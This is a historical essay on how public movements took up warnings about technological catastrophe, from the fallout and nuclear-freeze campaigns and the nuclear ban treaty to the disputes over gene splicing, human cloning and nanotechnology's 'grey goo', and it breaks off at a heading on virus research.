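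The committee began asking for teeth in December 1958. It collected them through schools, churches, scout groups, libraries and dentists, and gave each child a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Becker Medical Library at Washington University, whose dental school studied the teeth, puts the total at almost 15,000 in the first year and almost 300,000 by the survey's end in 1970. Strontium-90 levels in the teeth rose and fell with the tests. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much in their teeth as one born in 1950. The survey measured exposure but not illness, because nobody followed up the children's health.

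The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the test ban treaty of 1963. The dates make this doubtful. Children start losing baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have known the figure for those born in 1963 until late in the decade. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, did receive findings from the survey, but PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* describes the president as "already seeking a test ban treaty". The survey probably had more effect on the families who took part, since parents who sent a child's tooth to a laboratory had already accepted that it might contain fallout.

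### SANE and Women Strike for Peace

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) at first presented the nuclear danger as something close to a threat of extinction. Its first newspaper advertisement, in November 1957, had the headline "We Are Facing a Danger Unlike Any Danger That Has Ever Existed". Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and SANE's co-chairman, wrote the text, and 48 prominent Americans signed it.

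By 1958 the campaign's advertisements focused on harm to children. Time's *How Sane the SANE?* quotes one that warned of thousands of malformed children and of contamination in "the milk children drink". Harry Emerson Fosdick, a well-known New York minister, signed it, though he had said in a sermon soon after Hiroshima that no man or nation "was ever yet frightened into real brotherhood or peace".

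SANE also drew support from other movements. A 1960 booklet from the Greater New York Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy lists ministers, a rabbi, a Quaker official and a union leader among its sponsors. That May, thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden to hear speakers ranging from Alf Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate, to the socialist Norman Thomas. Meanwhile, the chemist Linus Pauling gathered scientists' signatures on a petition against the tests, so worried parents could point to experts who shared their concern.

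Women Strike for Peace relied most heavily on appeals to family. On 1 November 1961 thousands of women across the country walked out of their homes or jobs. In New York they gathered at the offices of the Atomic Energy Commission, the American mission to the United Nations and the Soviet embassy (Falzone 2012). When the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, summoned some of the women, their answers made people laugh and the newspapers took their side. New Histories calls this "a rhetorical victory in the name of middle-class motherhood". Similar suspicions of communism had badly damaged the atomic scientists, who could not defend themselves by appealing to motherhood.

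The campaign against fallout also relied on fear, and Boyer thinks this fear played a crucial role in producing the treaty, so his warning cannot apply to fear in general. Parents in 1958 feared fallout, a specific danger that governments could reduce by not testing bombs in the open air. The scientists of 1946 had needed rival powers to agree on a new system for running a whole industry.

### How much the campaigns caused

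The campaign had some success well before the Cuban missile crisis. In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Lawrence Wittner calls public concern a key factor in the moratorium on testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in October 1958. Wittner, the leading historian of the disarmament movement, is sympathetic to it and may overstate its influence, but the missile crisis cannot explain a moratorium that began four years earlier. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue, but the Soviet Union ended it in August 1961, and the others quickly resumed testing.

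The missile crisis of October 1962 then gave Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a strong reason to agree on a test ban. Jeffrey Sachs, in *How JFK Moved the World Towards Peace*, attributes the treaty to Kennedy's vision, eloquence and political skill. But Kennedy also had help from Cousins, the co-chairman of SANE. The Pope had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy asked him to raise the test ban as well.

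Early in 1963 the negotiations stalled. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three on-site inspections a year, believing this would satisfy the Americans, and felt betrayed when Kennedy demanded more. Cousins returned in April and talked to Khrushchev for six hours, until Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech offering a new approach to the Soviet Union, and wrote a draft. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty by 25 July.

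Cousins was an editor with powerful friends, and he might have gained this access without a movement. Wittner concedes that Cousins had connections but thinks that leading a movement magnified his influence.

Officials who were there gave the campaigners a good deal of credit. Wiesner said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling had persuaded Kennedy, rather than "the arms controllers inside government", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* reports that Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. These are recollections, but officials have little reason to share credit for their own achievements with outsiders.

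The missile crisis and the diplomacy probably explain why the treaty came in 1963 rather than earlier. The campaign helps explain why governments were discussing a test ban at all, and why the Senate approved one by 80 votes to 19. Cousins directed the public campaign for ratification through a citizens' committee that Kennedy had formed.

Framing bomb tests as a fallout problem may also have made a partial treaty easier to accept. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Negotiators had been arguing over inspections largely because underground tests are hard to detect from abroad, so exempting them removed the main obstacle. The ban still eliminated most of the fallout, and Kennedy could truthfully tell the public that he had ended the tests "which have so alarmed mankind".

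### Testing after the treaty

SANE had called an end to testing "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control", but most of the public lost interest once the treaty was in force. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, many activists were exhausted and others turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Protest revived in the late 1970s and grew into the nuclear freeze campaign.

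Both superpowers kept developing and building weapons. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair because the moratorium covered nearly three of the earlier years, but testing did not slow down. The physicist Bernard Feld wrote in 1975 that the treaty might be an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

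Wittner takes a more favorable view in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. He argues that the treaty and the campaign behind it reduced hostility between the superpowers, and points out that sixty years later only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If he is right, the treaty may have made nuclear war less likely even while the arsenals grew, though it is hard to separate its effect from that of the missile crisis.

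Focusing on the near-term harm from fallout helped to end atmospheric testing by the three powers that signed the 1963 treaty. Parents wanted strontium-90 out of the milk, and governments could give them that without giving up any bombs. The larger demand for disarmament was lost, even though no ally had weakened it. Most countries did not sign a treaty that also banned underground tests until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

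## The nuclear freeze, the left and the treaty to ban nuclear weapons

By the late 1970s American peace groups had recovered some energy but had no common demand. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who often spoke to them, thought they needed a demand they could win. In mid-1979 she suggested two goals, a freeze on nuclear weapons and military non-intervention abroad, but by December she had dropped the second.

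The main groups behind the meeting Forsberg addressed that month were already campaigning for the United States to stop building nuclear weapons unilaterally. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that she told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. Its central demand, as quoted in a hostile Heritage Foundation paper, *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, was that the two countries "adopt a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons".

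Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral". Voters could understand a freeze without knowing how a missile worked, which made it much easier to explain than the atomic scientists' plan for international control. Because the freeze would also bind the Soviet Union, opponents had a harder time calling it surrender. To gain this broader appeal, the peace groups gave up their call for the United States to act alone.

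### From town meetings to a million people in New York

Forsberg planned to win over the peace groups first, then large organisations, then "Middle America", and only then to enter electoral politics. To the leaders' dismay, enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put a freeze on the ballot as early as November 1980, and 59 of the 62 towns that voted approved it. Support for the freeze did not yet follow party lines. In an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), Forsberg recalled that some of the towns that approved the freeze also backed Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, on the same day.

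The freeze campaign's leaders worked hard to look respectable, turning down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and setting up their headquarters in St. Louis. Activists took freeze resolutions to organisations they already belonged to, so a congregation or a nurses' association often heard the case from one of its own members.

In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012) says the movement "seemed to come out of nowhere". The rally's theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", gave people who cared more about welfare cuts than nuclear weapons a reason to come. That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties held referendums on the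 freeze, covering about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the ten states and in all but three of the local votes.

The endorsements were just as broad. Wittner lists every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations, 25 national unions, more than 370 city councils, and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures. Many of the national organisations had never taken a position on defence before. Most of them adopted the freeze only in the first degree, passing a resolution and doing little else. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, had been hawkish for most of the Cold War and called for a freeze only in October 1983, after the House of Representatives had voted for one.

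Doctors gave much more of their time. Physicians for Social Responsibility toured the country describing what one bomb would do to the audience's own city: how many people would have severe burns, how few hospital beds would remain, and how many doctors would be dead. They concluded that because medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear war, preventing one was a medical duty. The atomic scientists had tried the same approach in 1946, but family doctors were more familiar to audiences than physicists from the bomb project.

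Besides signing, the Catholic bishops of the United States also made their own case for the freeze. Their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*, approved by 238 votes to 9 in May 1983, applied the Church's old doctrine of just war to nuclear weapons. That doctrine forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and harm out of proportion to the good at stake. The bishops therefore condemned attacks on cities, opposed any first use of nuclear weapons, and accepted deterrence only as a temporary step towards disarmament. An earlier draft had weakened their call to "halt" new weapons to "curb", but the bishops voted to restore "halt". Because they argued from Church doctrine, they did not depend on Forsberg's group for their reasons, and Catholic parishes could study the letter without joining a peace campaign.

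### What Congress did with the demand

Forsberg had asked the superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution that instead asked them to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, which left the timing to negotiators. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes that August. On 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops approved their letter, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

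The House had amended the text heavily by then. One amendment let the freeze lapse unless weapons reductions followed within a set period, which allowed doubtful members to present their vote as support for Reagan's own arms talks. The resolution was also nonbinding. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped, and dozens of members voted for both the resolution and the missile money. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar resolution.

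The political sociologist David Meyer has argued that Congress absorbed the freeze movement. Politicians won credit with its supporters by backing weaker measures, while activists moved from protest to lobbying for bills that sympathetic legislators had drafted. The votes on the MX missile fit his account well, but it may be a little too bleak, because in 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted.

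The freeze also had low salience for many voters. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found on average about 72 percent of Americans in favour and 20 percent against. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but Reagan, its chief opponent, won 49 states. Millions of people evidently supported the freeze but voted for him because they cared more about other issues.

### The Day After and nuclear winter

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. That was 62 percent of the people watching television at that hour, according to Overpeck's *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (2012). But polls taken soon afterwards found almost no change in opinion on defence policy.

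Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls were misleading. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards, asking how salient nuclear war was to them and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. These questions suit the film better than one about the defence budget, since a person can start worrying about nuclear war without changing their view on missiles. But a before-and-after survey also picks up the effects of other events, and in the week of the broadcast new American missiles arrived in West Germany and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva.

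President Reagan drew a lesson from the film that the peace movement would not have chosen. He saw it early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", according to Mental Floss. He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations in *Science* showing that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", blocking enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents even in summer. In the same issue a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction. The argument was politically attractive because it implied that a country that struck first might destroy itself even if nobody fired back, and that people in countries far from the fighting, such as India or Brazil, could starve because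 of a war their countries had no part in.

By 1986 other climate scientists had calculated a much milder cooling, and critics accused Sagan of having publicised his results too early. The Pentagon had accepted in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, then argued that this made deterrence and missile defence more necessary. In any case, the extinction frame came too late to explain the rise of the freeze, because the referendums, the rally and the House vote all preceded the *Science* papers. According to Wittner, press coverage of the campaign fell rapidly after 1983.

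### Whether the movement changed Reagan

Wittner thinks the campaign succeeded despite its defeats in Washington, and his best evidence comes from Reagan's officials. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told him the White House saw the freeze as "a serious partisan political threat" and organised officials from across the government to speak against it. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he startled his secretary of state by suggesting he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

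Protest in Europe had a more specific effect. NATO planned to place new American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20. In November 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. According to History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that evening, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners". The administration meant the offer to undercut the protesters. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it after he came to power, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on those terms in December 1987.

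Sceptics on the right credit Reagan's weapons with ending the Cold War. ZNetwork recalls George Bush saying that the Russians "couldn't keep up", and that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the conflict. Some on the left are also sceptical of the peace movement's influence. Fred Halliday, a scholar of international relations who sympathised with the movement, wrote in 1990 that, although it "pains me to say it", the movement had not played a major role in ending the Cold War. In *A Reply to Edward Thompson* he points out that no NATO country elected a government opposed to the new missiles, and that Margaret Thatcher's government, which accepted them, regarded the issue as a vote winner. *After Exterminism* (Bromley and Rosenberg, 1988) notes that the missiles left Europe after the "effective political defeat" of the protests in every country concerned, and that the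 initiative came from Moscow.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The protests clearly changed what Reagan said and, in the case of the zero option, what he offered. Without Gorbachev, the offer would probably have remained public relations. Wittner replies that the movement persuaded Gorbachev as well, and quotes him crediting physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations for his "new thinking". Gorbachev did meet their leaders often, but he also had a failing economy and good reason to flatter Western activists, so his thanks are weaker evidence of the movement's influence than McFarlane's alarm.

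The freeze never happened in the form Forsberg proposed. A retrospective from the Foreign Policy Association argues that the movement lost momentum because Reagan embraced disarmament, and that people then forgot the narrower goal of stopping production. It suggests that a global freeze might have kept India and Pakistan from becoming nuclear powers.

### E. P. Thompson's quarrel with the Marxist left

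In Britain the historian E. P. Thompson tried to persuade his fellow socialists to make opposing the bomb their first priority. Many Marxists believed that imperialism caused the Cold War, that the Soviet Union armed mainly in self-defence, and that talk of annihilation distracted from the class struggle, a complaint that part of today's left makes about AI. Thompson (1980), in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, called this attitude "immobilism". He mocked the idea that the bomb was just a thing and that "a Thing cannot be a historical agent".

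Thompson argued that nuclear weapons need laboratories, factories, ministries and secret services, which all have an interest in carrying on. In his view, each superpower's weapons justified the other's, and rulers on both sides came to need an enemy, because a permanent threat of war silenced dissent and excused their privileges. He concluded that the Cold War, whatever had started it, now kept itself going and shaped capitalist and communist societies in much the same way. It could lead to a war that nobody intended. He called the features of a society that push it towards "the extermination of multitudes" "exterminism".

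Thompson modelled exterminism on imperialism but argued that an empire creates its own opponents, the people it rules, whereas exterminism only confronts an equal rival, and the confrontation strengthens both. No oppressed class would therefore bring it down by fighting for its own interests. He concluded that exterminism was "not a 'class issue': it is a human issue", and that only an alliance of churches, trade unionists, ecologists, Eurocommunists and East European dissidents could stop it.

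He was careful about the scale of the threat. He expected a war to destroy northern civilisation, but thought that Australia, Argentina or South Africa might survive and later colonise what remained of Europe. Three years later, the nuclear winter papers made these southern countries look much less safe.

Some socialists accepted the danger but rejected the alliance. Harman (1980) complained that Thompson gave 12 million trade unionists no more prominence than half a million professionals or 45,000 university teachers. Socialist Worker's *An Open Letter to EP Thompson* (1981) praised his writings but argued that stopping the bomb would take a revolution.

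The critic Raymond Williams objected on different grounds. He argued that governments had "consciously sought and developed" nuclear weapons and had paid for each step from physics to missile, so the arms race had not simply drifted into being. In *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament* he also warned campaigners against merely restating the horrors of nuclear war, since the defenders of deterrence are the quickest to agree about them. Reagan's diary later supported his point. Williams also saw that loose agreement could fail. The Labour Party's 1980 conference passed motions from three different disarmament campaigns, which in his view left its leaders endless room for "double-talk".

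The American Marxist Mike Davis gave the fullest reply in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence* (1982). He conceded that socialists had produced no proper analysis of the arms race, but argued that seeing it as a self-propelling machine could not explain why American presidents had threatened nuclear war over Korea, Cuba and Vietnam in particular. He argued that the United States wanted nuclear superiority so that it could intervene against revolutions in the Third World without Soviet interference. He overstated the case when he wrote that Europe had seen no major war crisis since the Berlin airlift of 1948–49; American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin in 1961.

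Davis also saw that the vagueness of "exterminism" served a purpose. By blaming no one in particular for the arms race, the peace movement could avoid naming political opponents, which would have split the alliance. He called this a "benign sleight of hand". He wanted campaigners to oppose American intervention abroad as well as the missiles, a demand Forsberg had dropped in 1979 to win over Middle America. His version was probably the better guide to where a nuclear war might start, but the movement would have lost many of its churches and town meetings by adopting it.

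Williams and Davis were right that leaders made choices. If the arms race had been beyond leaders' control, Gorbachev could hardly have reversed so much of it within a few years. In *The Ends of Cold War* (1990), Thompson accepted some of the criticism of his determinism and explained that he had written a bleak essay, before any mass movement existed, partly to provoke his readers. His practical argument does not depend on that determinism. A nuclear war would kill workers whatever its cause, so socialists had good reason to work with people who explained the danger differently.

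The movement that followed looked more like Thompson's alliance than Harman's. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from about 4,000 members in 1979 to around 250,000 in 1983, counting local groups. Bromley and Rosenberg report that only 5 percent were manual workers and that two-thirds of the national members belonged to no union. The organised left contributed mainly through local government. More than 150 councils, most of them Labour-controlled, declared themselves nuclear-free zones, and their refusal to cooperate led the government to cancel a civil defence exercise in 1982. It is hard to say how much of this Thompson caused, because Labour's left had been using the nuclear issue in its fight with the party leadership since the mid-1970s.

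### ICAN and the turn to victims

By the 2000s most governments discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, and officials of the nuclear powers could always claim to know more than their critics about whether the weapons prevented war. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which an international federation of doctors launched in 2007, focused instead on what the weapons do to people, which a survivor of Hiroshima knows more about than a defence minister. Laura Reed describes the key step as "reframing from the existing national security mindset" to humanitarian impacts.

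The model for the ban was the 1997 treaty against landmines, which campaigners and sympathetic governments had won without the United States, Russia or China. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to hospitals, harvests and the climate. Red Cross staff explained that no relief agency could cope, an argument American doctors had made thirty years earlier. The UN General Assembly then called negotiations in which no country had a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

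The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021 and had 75 full members and 26 further signatories by the end of November 2026, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The members held their first review conference that week. A Finnish neurologist spoke there for IPPNW, the doctors' federation behind ICAN, and began with what medicine does "when there is no cure" (IPPNW, 2026). Karina Lester, whose father lost his sight after British tests in Australia in 1953, told Democracy Now! that her people still feel the effects (*100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026).

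The conference's declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The members' most practical decision was to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, though Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) says they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, and the total is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

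None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither have NATO's members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American weapons for protection. On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join, because the ban was incompatible with the deterrence that, in their view, had kept the peace for seventy years. Their refusal also follows from the treaty's design, because a country that joins must commit to disarm even if its enemies stay outside, whereas under the proposed freeze two rivals would have stopped together.

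ICAN hopes the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as the landmine treaty did for mines even among some armies that never signed. But an army can replace mines with other weapons fairly easily, and the nuclear powers believe nothing can replace the bomb. South Africa, which presided over the 2026 conference, is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It did so around 1990, long before the ban treaty existed.

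## Gene splicing, cloning, nanotechnology and virus research: when movements take up a threat on their own terms

The churches and peace groups that opposed the bomb mostly accepted the scientists' account of what it could do. Movements that took up later technologies kept less closely to the original warnings. In four disputes over biology and nanotechnology, people with other priorities took up the specialists' warning, and sometimes changed it so much that the resulting policy barely addressed the original worry. Few of the specialists predicted extinction, but they all feared that someone would create something that couldn't be undone.

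### Recombinant DNA comes to Cambridge City Hall

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, joins genetic material from different species. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to hold off on the riskiest gene-splicing experiments. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda.

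The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and released them on 23 June 1976. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for gene splicing.

The council was responding to an open quarrel over the laboratory and an exposé in a local weekly paper, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The laboratory's critics included Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years and once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. High-school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", and the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert remembers a City Hall official dressed as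 the American flag (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*). One slogan was "No recombination without representation", according to Cambridge Day.

The scientists at Asilomar had asked how to contain a dangerous organism. Cambridge residents also wanted to know who had the right to accept the danger on their behalf. Vellucci wanted a ban, but on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest containment levels. The council also appointed a board of citizens to study the matter, and it later extended the moratorium by three months.

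The board's members included a former city councillor, a doctor who specialised in infectious disease, and a public health nurse, according to the City of Cambridge. A structural engineer and a nun also served, and the owner of a heating-oil business chaired the board. None of them did gene-splicing research. The council asked them only whether research at the P3 level in Cambridge might harm public health there. They spent the autumn hearing scientists on both sides and held a debate in which the two sides questioned each other.

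In December they recommended letting the research go ahead with safeguards beyond the NIH's. Laboratories would have to write a safety manual, train all their staff and answer to a new city biohazards committee. The council made these proposals law in February 1977. The vote was unanimous because Vellucci gave up his ban and supported the ordinance (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*). The ordinance was the first local law of its kind in the country, and the committee still exists under a slightly different name.

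This was a workable judgement by people who had known almost nothing about the subject six months earlier. It delayed Harvard and MIT by about seven months. The ordinance let companies know in advance what the city would require, but Cambridge Day is probably too generous in crediting the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square, since companies already had good reason to settle near two great universities. The board was also lucky in its subject. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, and decades of gene splicing have caused no known epidemic, so Cambridge never found out how well its rules would work against a grave danger.

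### Cloned babies and research embryos

The bioethicist Leon Kass had been warning against human cloning for about 25 years when Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, he told Congress in 2001 that once laboratories produced cloned embryos, "the eugenic revolution will have begun", and that biotechnology threatened a "post-human" future. On this view, humanity might permanently lose something essential even though cloning would kill nobody, which comes close to the second half of the definition of an existential risk.

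The right-to-life movement, the largest to take up cloning, was concerned instead with the destruction of embryos. Scientists hoped to clone embryos for medical research and then destroy them to extract stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. "Our purpose is precisely [to oppose] the destruction of the embryo," Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee told National Journal. In a smaller group on the left, feminists such as Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, worried that a market for human eggs would tempt women into risky hormone treatment. Some environmentalists in this group opposed the patenting and engineering of life in general.

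Almost everyone in the debate, including the biotechnology industry, opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A bill from the Republican Dave Weldon would have made it a crime to clone a human embryo for any purpose, with up to ten years in prison. A rival bill from another Republican, James Greenwood, would have banned cloning babies for ten years but let scientists clone embryos for research.

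In July 2001 activists on both sides of the abortion issue lobbied together for Weldon's bill (Willing, *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning*, 2001). The House rejected the narrower alternative by 249 to 178 and passed Weldon's bill by 265 to 162. The majority consisted of 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents (Beliefnet, *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning*, 2001). One of the independents, Bernie Sanders, had allied himself on this issue with Tom DeLay, a leader of the Republican right. But only about a dozen liberal Democrats joined them, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, and the House otherwise divided largely as it did on abortion.

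The left-wing part of the coalition soon broke up. In January 2002, 67 progressives signed a statement calling for a total ban on cloning, circulated by the anti-biotechnology campaigner Jeremy Rifkin. According to The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, which argued for the alliance, the two camps shared a belief in the intrinsic value of life and opposed cloning "for different reasons". When The American Prospect contacted the signatories for *Sins of Petition*, several backed away. The historian Howard Zinn had to ask the interviewer how stem cells differ from cloned embryos, and said he regretted signing because "I didn't really know the issues". The sociologist Stanley Aronowitz could not remember signing, which he blamed on getting a hundred emails a day. Meanwhile, the National Right to Life Committee ran advertisements boasting of support from environmental and women's health organisations.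 The American Prospect favoured research cloning and its article clearly took pleasure in the signatories' embarrassment, but they made their retractions on the record.

The Senate had already failed to pass a ban in 1998, when a broad Republican bill won only 42 votes to end debate, against 54. The biotechnology industry had lobbied hard to defeat it, and then made no effort to pass the narrower Democratic ban that it officially supported. In 2002 each of the two rival bills was a few votes short of a majority. Both sides proposed compromises, and the President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning by 10 votes to 7, but the Senate postponed its vote and never held it. The House passed Weldon's ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, and the Senate again did nothing. In the spring of 2005 senators reintroduced both kinds of bill. That year the United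 Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning, by 84 to 34.

The Senate could not pass a ban on cloned babies, which everybody agreed on, because each side preferred no law to the other's law. A senator who believed that embryos were human beings could hardly vote for the narrow ban, because it would let scientists create cloned embryos as long as the embryos were never born. Senators who supported abortion rights feared that protecting a cloned embryo would raise the legal status of every other embryo. Sunstein's advice to agree on the result and leave the principle alone works only where legislators can write a law that doesn't address the principle, and any federal ban on cloned babies would have seemed to settle the question of research embryos one way or the other.

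Kass's own worry got little attention. The Center for Genetics and Society says that senators in the 1998 debate treated the issue as a conflict between medical progress and the rights of the embryo, and said very little about eugenics. The centre was campaigning for a moratorium on research cloning, so it had reason to complain, but the votes support its account.

### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He also warned that they might escape and convert the living world into more of themselves, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning to a far larger audience in *Wired* magazine.

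The ETC Group, a small environmental organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, took up nanotechnology soon afterwards. Its report *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, recommended a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing, as Drexler's idea is known, and a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Only four of the report's 80 pages dealt with molecular manufacturing. Most of it concerned things ETC already cared about, such as corporate monopolies, jobs, poor countries and toxic particles. ETC preferred to warn of "green goo", meaning engineered living things that run out of control.

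Prince Charles ordered several copies, and that spring the tabloids announced that he feared grey goo. ETC Group complained in *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* that the headlines had ignored the rest of the report. In July 2004 the prince wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet. ETC praised him for setting aside what it now called a "fictional notion".

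By then the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, published at the end of July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The academies took nanoparticles more seriously, because a substance can behave quite differently in the body when its particles are that small. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. ETC had helped on this point. An official at a federally funded nanotechnology centre told the Taipei Times (2003) that ETC was the first group outside science to address toxicity, though its talk of green goo dismayed him.

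In the United States, scientists and companies worked harder to keep Drexler's worry out of the discussion. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that a molecular assembler could not work because the "fingers" it would need to control each atom were too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would guide whole reactive molecules into place. Smalley ended their published exchange in December 2003 by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

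A draft of the 2003 law that greatly increased federal spending on nanotechnology required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, the question in dispute. According to The New Atlantis, the final version instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

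Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, attributed this to money. He said researchers from many fields had applied the exciting word "nanotechnology" to anything with very small features, then feared that public alarm about his version would endanger their grants. He had an obvious interest in believing this, but the industry group's admission supports him. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology* accepts that the back-room politics may well have happened but doubts that a shortage of funds explains why so little experimental evidence existed.

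Drexler himself dropped part of the warning. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, since factories that could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition between countries. That danger could arise without an accident, since it requires only a government that wants better weapons. Neither the tabloids nor the academies paid it much attention.

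### Viruses, from risk estimates to Wuhan

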